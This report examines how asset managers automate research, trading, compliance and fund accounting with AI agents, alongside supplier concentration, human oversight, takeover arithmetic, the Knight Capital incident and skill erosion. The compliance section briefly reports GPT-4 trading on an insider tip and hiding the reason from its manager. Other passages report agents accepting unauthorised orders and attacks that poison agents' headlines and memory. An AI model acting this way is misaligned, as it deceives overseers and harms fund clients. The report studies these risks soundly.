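# Human Oversight and Provider Concentration as Asset Managers Automate with AI

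## What asset managers automate and who supplies the AI

An asset manager is a firm that invests money for others, through funds that many investors share or through separate accounts for single clients. Its work ranges from reading company filings to calculating the value of a fund's shares, usually daily. Computers have done parts of this work for decades, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote out in full. Firms have since added foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that many different products run on. They have also begun to use AI agents, which take actions through connected tools instead of only giving answers.

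Automation raises concerns about whether people can still step in when a system fails, and about many firms renting their AI from the same few companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control, and that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together.

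### One trade, from research to client report

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, follows a fictional trade in Nvidia shares. On day 1, a false headline, "NVDA upgraded", appears in an agent's news feed, and the agent files a note that the company has good prospects. Two purchases follow, of 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. By day 9 the position has lost money and the firm starts a review. At an asset manager, such a trade would pass through eight steps, and AI has automated some of them much more than others.

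Automation has gone furthest in research. *BlackRock, Vanguard, Fidelity lead inaugural AI index for asset managers* (Randall, 2026) describes BlackRock's Asimov, a platform of agents that analyses earnings transcripts and research notes and draws on more than 1,000 trading signals. Man Group, a hedge fund firm, has agents formulate and test trading hypotheses. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund. About half of its roughly 700 employees write their own tools with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026). The tools monitor the 7,000 companies the fund invests in and help staff prepare for meetings.

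Research failures often resemble the Nvidia headline, a bad input that looks normal. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers used look-alike letters and hidden text to alter headlines on a single day. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. Research can also go wrong without an attack. Another team tested leading models on prediction-market questions whose outcomes were not yet known. Every model's stated confidence exceeded what its record justified, and extra reasoning widened the gap.

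The next step, portfolio construction, decides how much of each asset to hold. Mercer, an investment consultancy, found that managers commonly use AI to generate ideas and signals, but far fewer use it for portfolio construction or trade execution. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a design in which several agents handle strategic asset allocation, the long-run division of a portfolio among stocks, bonds and other classes. Bridgewater, another hedge fund firm, runs a $4.5 billion fund, AIA Macro, that uses machine learning to produce, test and assess investment ideas. However, Bridgewater, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citadel do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times article summarized in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report.

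Most problems in portfolio construction involve position size. If an agent's stated confidence determines the size of a position, overconfidence leads to an oversized holding. In one study, researchers corrupted single components of trading agents, such as the record of portfolio holdings. Small changes grew into extreme concentration and large losses, and the risk controls were not triggered.

An order turns the decision into an instruction, such as to buy 2,000 shares for a particular fund at or below a set price. Ordinary software has long filled in and routed these instructions. AI agents can now draft them too, and the main risk is an order that nobody with authority wanted. In a small set of test cases, an agent that could trade directly accepted all 36 unauthorised actions that researchers tried, while an agent with the rules written into its prompt still accepted 20.

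Execution means finding someone to trade with, splitting a large order into pieces and choosing when to trade. The Norwegian fund, though generally cautious about AI, uses it to analyse when to trade. Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, told Norway's parliament that the fund cut its trading costs by 30% between 2023 and 2025, saving 4.8 billion kroner. He called AI a significant part of a range of measures, so the saving can't be attributed to AI alone. When execution fails, a fund makes the right trade at a bad price, for instance because a large order reaches the market too fast and moves the price against the fund. It is hard to tell how often language-model agents would do this, because researchers almost never measure how the agents' orders affect prices.

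Compliance staff check that a trade fits the client's mandate, the firm's limits and the law, with some checks before the order is sent and some after. AI mainly helps them with reading. Tangen, for example, mentions legal staff who get through cases more quickly. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* imagines a hedge fund where one agent monitors risk against limits and reports to a human, but adds that asset managers are not necessarily putting autonomous agents on their charts yet. A check can fail to block a trade that breaks the rules, even when an agent explains the trade fluently. In one simulation, agents cited the rules and sounded compliant but still attempted orders that broke them. In another, GPT-4 received an insider tip while acting as a trader under pressure. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually left the real reason out of its report to its manager.

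Settlement is the exchange of shares for cash, normally a day or two after the trade. Fund accountants then compare the firm's records with those of its brokers and its custodian, the bank that holds the assets, and calculate the fund's net asset value, which determines the price of a fund share. The consultancy BCG (2026) writes that AI agents can reconcile these values across custodians, process events such as dividends, and pass true exceptions to people. This describes what the technology can do, so it is weak evidence of how many firms have automated this work.

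In the Nvidia example, the agent's own record shows 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. If nobody notices, the valuation includes 200 shares that the fund does not own, and everyone who buys into the fund or redeems from it that day does so at a slightly wrong price. Ren and colleagues found no study in which researchers plant faults in an agent's record and then reconcile that record with a broker's.

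The last step is communication with clients. According to Cerulli's *AI Adoption at Institutional Asset Managers Accelerates* (2026), 81% of institutional sales and service teams use AI to write and refine answers to requests for proposals, the long questionnaires that large investors send out before they choose a manager. The typical error at this step is a plausible but false statement. In the Nvidia case, the quarterly report would attribute the purchase to an upgrade that never happened, after the original headline had passed through every earlier step.

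### Four layers of suppliers

The tools in these eight steps depend on a supply chain with four layers. The first is chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. The second is cloud companies, which fill data centres with these chips and rent out computing power and storage. The third is developers such as Anthropic, which train foundation models. Customers usually access these models over the internet, on cloud machines. The fourth is the application that analysts or accountants use, such as a research assistant or a reconciliation tool.

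Asset managers enter this chain at different layers. The Norwegian fund moved to a cloud platform in 2018, and its staff now build applications on Claude, so they know which model they use. A manager that buys a finished product from a software vendor often has a contract only with that vendor. Some companies operate at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models.

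A buyer of a finished application may therefore not know which model is inside it. The vendor may treat its choice of model as a trade secret, send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or switch developers when prices change. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors also update the models they host, so even when a firm knows the model's name, the configuration it tested may not be the one now running. Descriptions of a model can also be wrong. In one audit of models from 2026, their knowledge of events ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated. As a result, a firm can buy two applications from two vendors, believe that each is a backup for the other, and run both on the same model.

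### Who acts, and who can stop it

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, stop and correct an automated system. The terms for its different forms are easiest to explain with a single order. Suppose an agent has to sell 50,000 shares for a fund.

With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the sale, but a trader must approve it before any order reaches the market. With a human on the loop, the agent sells the shares in small batches by itself while the trader watches a screen and can step in. A kill switch halts the system's activity at once, here by cancelling every batch still waiting in the market.

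If the trader uses the kill switch after 30,000 shares have been sold, the fund still holds 20,000 that it meant to sell. Someone has to find out exactly which batches went through, judge whether the plan still makes sense and finish the job. Takeover is when people assume a task after the automated system that did it has failed or been stopped. The fallback is whatever they then work with, which might be a phone call to a broker, an older rule-based program or a second provider's system. Takeover is harder than pressing the switch because it requires a person who knows the position and has the time and tools to act on it.

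Many firms in 2026 use AI more modestly, as decision support, where the system supplies analysis and a person decides. The Norwegian fund currently works this way. Its head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, expects to trust agents with some decisions eventually, so that "we just monitor what it does", which would put his colleagues on the loop. The fund has not done so yet because the tools still make errors.

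### What firms report and what consultancies forecast

The best recent figures on autonomy come from the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Only the full questionnaire, which 105 of them completed, had detailed questions about agents.

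Among all respondents, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit the comparison. The table below shows how the 105 full respondents described their agents, and its last column applies the terms defined above.

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | Makes the decision |
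| Act within set rules | 46% | Usually on the loop |
| Act alone in part, with approval for some actions | 22% | In the loop for those actions |
| Start and carry out actions with broad autonomy | 2% | Little involvement in real time |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. They are percentages of firms, not decisions, so a company whose only rule-bound agent sorts support tickets counts as much toward the 46% as one whose agents handle client money. The most widespread agents are for office productivity and coding. The 2% amounts to about two firms.

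Even fewer firms, at most 9%, expect to use AI agents to execute trades within a year. The same upper limit applies to initiating payments and to approving outcomes for customers. The trading figure excludes conventional algorithms, which already carry out much of the execution in liquid markets.

Firms reported on themselves, and the regulators offer the survey results as evidence about the participants, not as a full picture of the sector. The headline figures also combine asset managers with banks and insurers. Still, these figures fit what is known about the supply chain. Only 24% of firms told the regulators that they understood their third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

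Mercer surveyed only asset managers, 131 of them, in February 2026. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, 27% were running pilots and 18% had not integrated it at all. These answers are also self-reported. When asked about benefits, 69% named greater efficiency and only 8% named better returns or lower volatility. Of the 30 large managers in the index that Randall describes, only three have publicly disclosed what they earn or expect to earn from AI.

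Forecasts of automation are much higher. BCG expects that 70% to 80% of standard execution work, including pre-trade checks and order monitoring, will be able to run autonomously. In operations, it projects 55% to 65% more capacity at roughly 40% lower cost. In the same report, BCG acknowledges that most asset managers are still focused on pilots and small productivity gains, and that they trail banks in putting AI into core processes. BCG has an interest in large numbers because it sells such transformations, and its percentages describe potential. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term outcome, with agents serving as supervised assistants and tightly constrained execution tools. This is closer to what the surveys show.

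BCG recommends fewer layers and fewer "redundant review loops", warns that 80% automation is not enough to capture the real gains, and expects companies to redeploy 50% to 65% of traditional junior-heavy analyst capacity. Some of those layers are surely waste, but at others a person would have noticed the 200 missing shares. The Norwegian fund plans no cut in headcount but expects roles to move from back-office administration towards investment.

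The argument to be tested is that firms that automate a task gradually lose the staff, time and practice they would need to do it themselves when the system fails. Provider concentration makes this worse, because a fault at one supplier can force many firms to do the work themselves at the same time and can disable their fallbacks along with their main systems.

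## How much time and manual capacity people have after a failure

Whether people can step in after a failure depends on how much time they have and how much of the work they can do by hand. A firm can estimate both with simple arithmetic, and could measure most of the inputs in a drill.

### Six steps and four kinds of failure

Stepping in after a failure means noticing it, finding its cause, deciding what to do, stopping the system, repairing the damage and carrying on the work. The order can vary. A trader may stop an agent before anyone knows what is wrong with it, and colleagues may have to carry on the work while engineers are still looking for the cause.

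In an outage, the system goes down or nobody can reach it. Staff notice quickly and have nothing to stop, but carrying on without the system is hard because work keeps arriving.

A silent error is a plausible but wrong result from a system that seems to be running normally. Noticing it is the hardest step. In the Nvidia example, the firm began its review only after a loss on day 9, but losses are an unreliable sign of silent errors. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, attackers changed trading agents' decisions, and the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that investigated only its losses would have missed at least half of these attacks.

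A harmful action is something the system should not have done, such as sending orders that nobody authorised, and the hardest step is stopping it in time. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets global standards for financial regulation, warned in draft guidance in June 2026 that the risks of AI agents "can materialise at great speed" and that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to undo. The draft also suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea from the final version in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), and warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Unexpected behaviour can slow the response, because a head trader has a fair idea of the mistakes a junior might make but much less idea of what to watch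 for in an agent.

In the remaining kind, a vendor updates or replaces the model without telling the customer. Finding the cause is the hardest step, because nothing in the firm's own code or data has changed. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal relies on a licensed model that converts news text into numbers. A vendor upgrade could shift the strategy's returns without triggering any of the fund's alerts, because no single part of the system is broken. Repair may be difficult too, as the FSB notes that some AI systems are hard or impossible to roll back to an earlier version.

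Ren and colleagues found that research on operational risk in trading agents deals mainly with deliberate attacks, and much less with outages and vendor updates. So the evidence is thinnest for the two kinds of failure that depend most on the provider.

### The time condition

People prevent serious harm only if

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + action time < time until the harm becomes serious

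"Action" here means stopping the system. If the loss builds up at a steady rate, its size is

loss = loss per minute × total delay in minutes

Suppose an execution agent stops recording its completed sales, so it goes on selling shares the fund meant to keep. It sells $3 million worth a minute. Each dollar sold by mistake costs the fund half a cent, partly because the sales push the price down and partly because the fund has to buy the shares back. The fund therefore loses $15,000 a minute. If the firm regards a $300,000 loss as serious, its staff have 20 minutes to stop the agent before the loss reaches that level.

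| What the staff do | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Stop | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause, then stop the agent | 5 min | 20 min | 10 min | 5 min | 40 min | $600,000 |
| The same, with diagnosis twice as fast | 5 min | 10 min | 10 min | 5 min | 30 min | $450,000 |
| Stop the agent first | 5 min | later | 10 min | 5 min | 20 min | $300,000 |
| Stop first, on the trader's own authority | 5 min | later | 1 min | 5 min | 11 min | $165,000 |

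In this example, permission to act without a diagnosis helps more than better diagnostic tools. Acting this way only works when a pause does little harm. Here the fund stops selling for a while, but halting an agent halfway through a hedge could leave the fund with more risk than the original fault did.

Detection may take longer than the five minutes assumed. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and that catching such errors in real time can be very difficult. The steady loss rate is also a simplification, because a large mistaken position moves prices, so each further minute tends to cost more than the last. If the loss rate rises linearly from zero, the total loss grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the loss.

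### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, ran out of time in this way in 2012. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault began years earlier. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the market. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

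In July 2012 Knight added new code to the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Staff installed it in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

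At 9:30 the orders on seven servers went through correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders for customers whose trades were already complete. Senior staff saw the positions building up right at the open but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account that held them also collected trades from other sources. The main monitoring tool fell behind when volumes were high, sent no automatic alerts, and did not show the limits for those positions.

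The SEC gives the order of what happened next but no clock times. Knight left the router connected to the market while its technology team searched for the fault. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion short, meaning that it owed shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

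The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The account that collected the positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have tripped within roughly the first second, faster than any human could have acted. Knight already had the technique, since one of its trading groups used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

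Knight's staff had their best chance to act before the market opened, in the 89 minutes between the first email and 9:30. That was about twice as long as the failure lasted, and Knight lost no money from the fault in that time. After 9:30, staff noticed the trouble at once and then spent the time diagnosing it, as the top row of the table above shows. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

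Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly kept using test data to quote prices on the Monday after a weekend disaster recovery test. This cost nearly $7.5 million, and the SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that exact problem.

Knight's failure did not involve AI. Power Peg was ordinary code that did the same thing every time, and an engineer could have found the fault by comparing the eight servers. That sort of comparison is less reliable with AI agents. In one set of tests reviewed by Ren and colleagues, researchers reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs, and the most capable models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. An engineer who reruns a suspicious trade and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the cause is chance, a changed input or a changed model. On a non-finance benchmark of failed runs by teams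 of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but wrong diagnoses still seem more likely with agents than with a router like Knight's, and a wrong diagnosis made Knight's failure worse.

The size of Knight's losses is a weaker guide to what an asset manager could lose, because Knight sent its own orders straight to the exchanges and an asset manager usually trades through brokers. The 2010 rule requires those brokers to block orders above preset limits for each customer, so an asset manager's agent that kept placing orders by mistake should reach the broker's limit fairly soon. The limit would not stop an order of normal size for the wrong share.

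Another firm's failure can also affect asset managers. That morning, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Other investors trading those stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Many asset managers might have to improvise the decision to disconnect, as Knight did. Aldridge and Krawciw found that of 75 large US money managers that disclose AI use in regulatory filings, only 24 report a formal governance policy. A firm without a policy seems unlikely to have decided in advance when to disconnect, and even a formal policy may not cover it.

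### The backlog

After people stop a system, somebody still has to do its work. The FSB describes an insurer whose underwriting team receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. An assessment done by hand took one business day in simple cases and two to three days in complex ones. An AI system now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the team reviews the draft. If the AI fails, the insurer will need enough people to do the assessments by hand to get back to the old turnaround.

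Suppose a system at an asset manager handles 400 tasks an hour, such as mismatches between a fund's trade records and its brokers' records, and the remaining staff can do 60 an hour by hand. During an outage the backlog grows by 340 tasks an hour, so after four hours there are 1,360 undone. The restored system handles 600 an hour, but 400 of those are new arrivals, which leaves 200 an hour for the backlog. Clearing it takes another 6.8 hours. An outage that starts at 10 a.m. would therefore affect the work until almost 9 p.m., if tasks kept arriving at the same rate. In general,

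backlog = (arrivals per hour − tasks done by hand per hour) × hours of outage

time to clear = backlog ÷ (restored system's tasks per hour − arrivals per hour)

The second formula depends heavily on spare capacity. If the restored system could process only 450 tasks an hour, the same backlog would take 27 hours to clear.

An outage also lasts longer for the firm than for the provider. *Frontier and agentic AI*, from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, uses "trusted recovery" to mean restoring operations with confidence in the data and transaction records, not just restoring service. If staff need two hours to check the records before they switch the system back on, the backlog in the example reaches 2,040 and takes 10.2 hours to clear.

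The table below varies the number of staff. Each person does 10 tasks an hour. Of the 400 tasks that arrive each hour, 50 are urgent, for example because a payment depends on them. Staff do the urgent tasks first. In the last column, three functions of the same size fail together and share the same staff.

| Staff | Backlog after 4 hours | Hours to clear | Urgent tasks undone, one function down | Urgent tasks undone, three functions down |
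|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 800 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,360 | 6.8 | 0 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,480 | 7.4 | 80 | 480 |
| 0 | 1,600 | 8.0 | 200 | 600 |

The capacity condition is that staff must be able to do urgent tasks at least as fast as they arrive. When one function fails, 50 urgent tasks arrive each hour. Six people can do 60 tasks an hour, so they keep up, but three people fall behind from the start. Six people do not meet the condition when two or three functions fail at once. A manager who looked only at the total backlog might well approve a cut from six people to three, because it adds only 120 tasks to 1,360.

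These figures are probably too optimistic. They depend on the same people being able to do all three jobs and tell immediately which tasks are urgent, although the failed system may have been the one that sorted them. They also leave out dependencies between the functions. For example, a fund's accountants can't finish a valuation until someone has corrected the positions it is based on. Finally, the figures are based on people working at full speed from the first minute, although automation may have weakened the skill and attention this requires.

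### Slow functions

One could object that this matters mainly for trading and payments, because research, where automation has gone furthest, is less urgent. A long-term investor loses little by buying a share two days later, and a quarterly client report can usually be written a day later.

This is largely right for outages in research and reporting. It can also hold for errors if someone finds them before anyone acts on them. If a draft report mentions the upgrade that never happened, an editor who spots the mistake can delete the sentence.

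Errors in slow work often take a long time to detect. The hypothetical hedge fund that Aldridge and Krawciw describe has a Sharpe ratio, which is return above cash divided by volatility, of more than 2. Suppose the vendor's upgrade cuts it from 2 to 1. Because returns are noisy, detecting a change at the usual standard of two standard errors takes about (2 ÷ the change in the ratio)² years, which is four years in this case. Even if the upgrade destroyed the strategy's advantage, detecting that from returns would take a year. The fund would have plenty of time to respond, but it would be very unlikely to know from its returns that it should. If its staff ran the same test documents through the model every morning, they could probably spot the upgrade within a day.

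Repair also takes more work the longer an error goes unnoticed. Ren and colleagues explain that reviewers have to trace the error back to its cause and then forward to every decision it affected. In the Nvidia example, they must find both purchases and leave alone an unrelated bond trade from day 4. This is manageable after nine days but may not be after a year of daily trading. Restarting the agent may not help, because in the TradeTrap experiments, which Ren and colleagues also review, false entries in an agent's memory persisted from one session to the next.

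Some work becomes urgent only near its deadline. Client reports are urgent in the days before they are due, and fund accountants have a deadline every day.

Extra time is also of no use without enough people. If staff at the Norwegian fund had to check its 7,000 companies by hand, at half a day each, this would take 3,500 working days, or five for each of its roughly 700 employees, which would be difficult but possible. At a manager with the same portfolio and 20 analysts, each analyst would need 175 working days, and the first checks would be about eight months old by the time the last were done.

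## How automation erodes the skill and attention needed to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why automation leaves people less able to take over. The paper is about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator mostly watches, and takes over only in the rare cases that the system can't handle, which tend to be the hardest.
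2. Skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need. An operator who used to be experienced may be inexperienced again by the time a failure comes.
3. A failure usually calls for unusual actions, so the operator then needs more skill than on an ordinary day.
4. Someone who has not been running the process knows little about its current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
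5. Watching does not keep the operator ready. Even motivated people cannot keep their eyes on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

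She drew on earlier studies of plant operators and pilots rather than running her own experiment. Her argument applies only where people are supposed to take over. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. An asset manager can set up a tool that summarises company filings to shut down this way. A half-finished hedge is more like her example of an aircraft in the air, which somebody has to keep flying.

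This argument involves several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, practice can restore a faded skill, but it won't make an opaque model easier to follow.

### Skills that fade without use

Suppose an agent has spent three years processing mergers and share splits for a fund. If it fails on the day of a complicated merger, a fund accountant has to remember how to convert the old holding into new shares and cash, and which records to correct afterwards.

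The most detailed evidence on which skills last comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They still read the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, which tracks the plane's position and moves it on to the next step of the route, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error.

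The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have alerted pilots to them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it and 13 diagnosed the problem, but 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, 15 noticed but only nine found the cause. Pilots who said they practised such problems in training did no better, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

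Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they could not compare the results with how well the same pilots had navigated years earlier. Their evidence that skills decay comes partly from an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. This is bad news for asset managers, whose manual work involves almost no hand-eye skill and consists mainly of remembering procedures, knowing how far a process has got and recognising odd results.

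The closest case to fund operations comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, interviewed accountants there who had relied for seven years on software that calculated depreciation on clients' fixed assets. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general system that lacked this function. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. The old software had automatically allocated certain differences between accounting and tax depreciation, and nobody had taken over this step because the accountants did not know it existed. The firm had to call in the old vendor's consultants to correct the reports. It then made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering.

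This evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly at one firm, and the researchers did not test anyone's skills. The errors and the cost of fixing them were real, though. The firm also chose when to make the switch, whereas an outage comes without notice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on mathematics or reading tasks. Those who lost an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had one. That is too little time for skills to decay, so the participants probably lost patience instead. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, also warns that such drops may reflect motivation, and that there is little evidence on how long they last. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026)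 cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who detected no later loss of skill after AI assistance.

### Losing track of what the system is doing

Even a person whose skills are intact can lose track of a system's work in a single morning. Suppose an agent has sold 30,000 of a fund's 50,000 shares when somebody stops it. A trader who had sold those shares by hand would know which brokers had found buyers and how the price had reacted to each batch, while one who had only watched might know little more than the total.

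Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this kind of takeover. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and studied what people did after it failed. Slower decisions after the failure were accompanied by a poorer grasp of the situation. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it.

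Casner and colleagues asked the 16 pilots in their study about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The study was small and could not assign mind-wandering at random, so it is hard to say which caused which.

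A trader who takes over from a faulty agent may not have enough time to catch up. In the earlier example of a faulty execution agent, the fund had 20 minutes before its loss became serious. If the trader needed the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators took to get a feel for their plant, catching up could take all of that time. Boredom is probably less of a problem on a trading desk than in a control room, because a trader's screen changes constantly. It seems a bigger risk in reconciliation, where an agent may match thousands of records correctly before it gets one wrong.

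### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the Nvidia example, the agent's record shows 200 more shares than the broker's statement. An accountant who has seen correct records from the agent every day for two years may assume that the broker's statement is out of date.

The accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed stopped checking in much the same way. They sent the software's reports to the tax agency without examining them, and when the agency asked questions, one accountant pasted in the answers that the software suggested. "There was no danger, because [it] worked," another said, and the software did work for seven years. This kind of trust comes from a good record, so people will check a system less the better it performs.

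People may also stop practising their own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people who discussed news items with an AI immediately judged them better. Over the following weeks, their unaided ability to recognise real items stayed about the same, but they got worse at spotting fake ones, which an analyst would need to do to catch the false Nvidia upgrade.

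The best-known evidence from professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

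The doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have lost that much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Reduced attention therefore seems a better explanation than forgetting.

The study also had AI-assisted examinations, in which the doctors found adenomas 25.3% of the time. These allow a useful calculation:

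drop when the AI is off = gain from the AI + loss of unaided performance

(25.3 − 22.4) = (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4)

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

The doctors did worse with the AI than they had done without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The AI may have reduced detection, or something else may have lowered it on all days. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The random assignment does not rule out another cause, because it applied only to days after the AI had arrived. The six-point drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but their study is observational, and some of the drop may have nothing to do with AI.

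### Fewer juniors who could become experts

Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. At an asset manager, a junior fund accountant may learn to recognize the mismatches that matter by clearing hundreds of unimportant ones. If an AI agent clears them all, the firm saves money but may later lack a senior accountant with that skill.

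Suppose a team has ten experts and loses one a year. It hires three juniors a year, and one in three becomes an expert after five years, so the team stays at ten. Now the firm cuts its hiring to one junior a year. For the first five years, a manager who tracked only the number of experts would see no harm, because the juniors already hired keep moving up. After that, the team gains an expert only every third year while still losing one every year, so eleven years after the cut it has six experts left.

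Managers are already planning for fewer such tasks. In City AM's *Royal London*, Rob Middleton, chief data officer of Royal London Asset Management, says of manual data work, "forget about it". He expects analysts to spend much less time gathering data and more on interpretation and oversight. This is one executive's opinion, and it fits BCG's forecast about junior analysts. Neither Middleton nor BCG estimates how many experts the industry will lack.

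Experiments on learning suggest that the concern is reasonable. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which people need to do when they take over.

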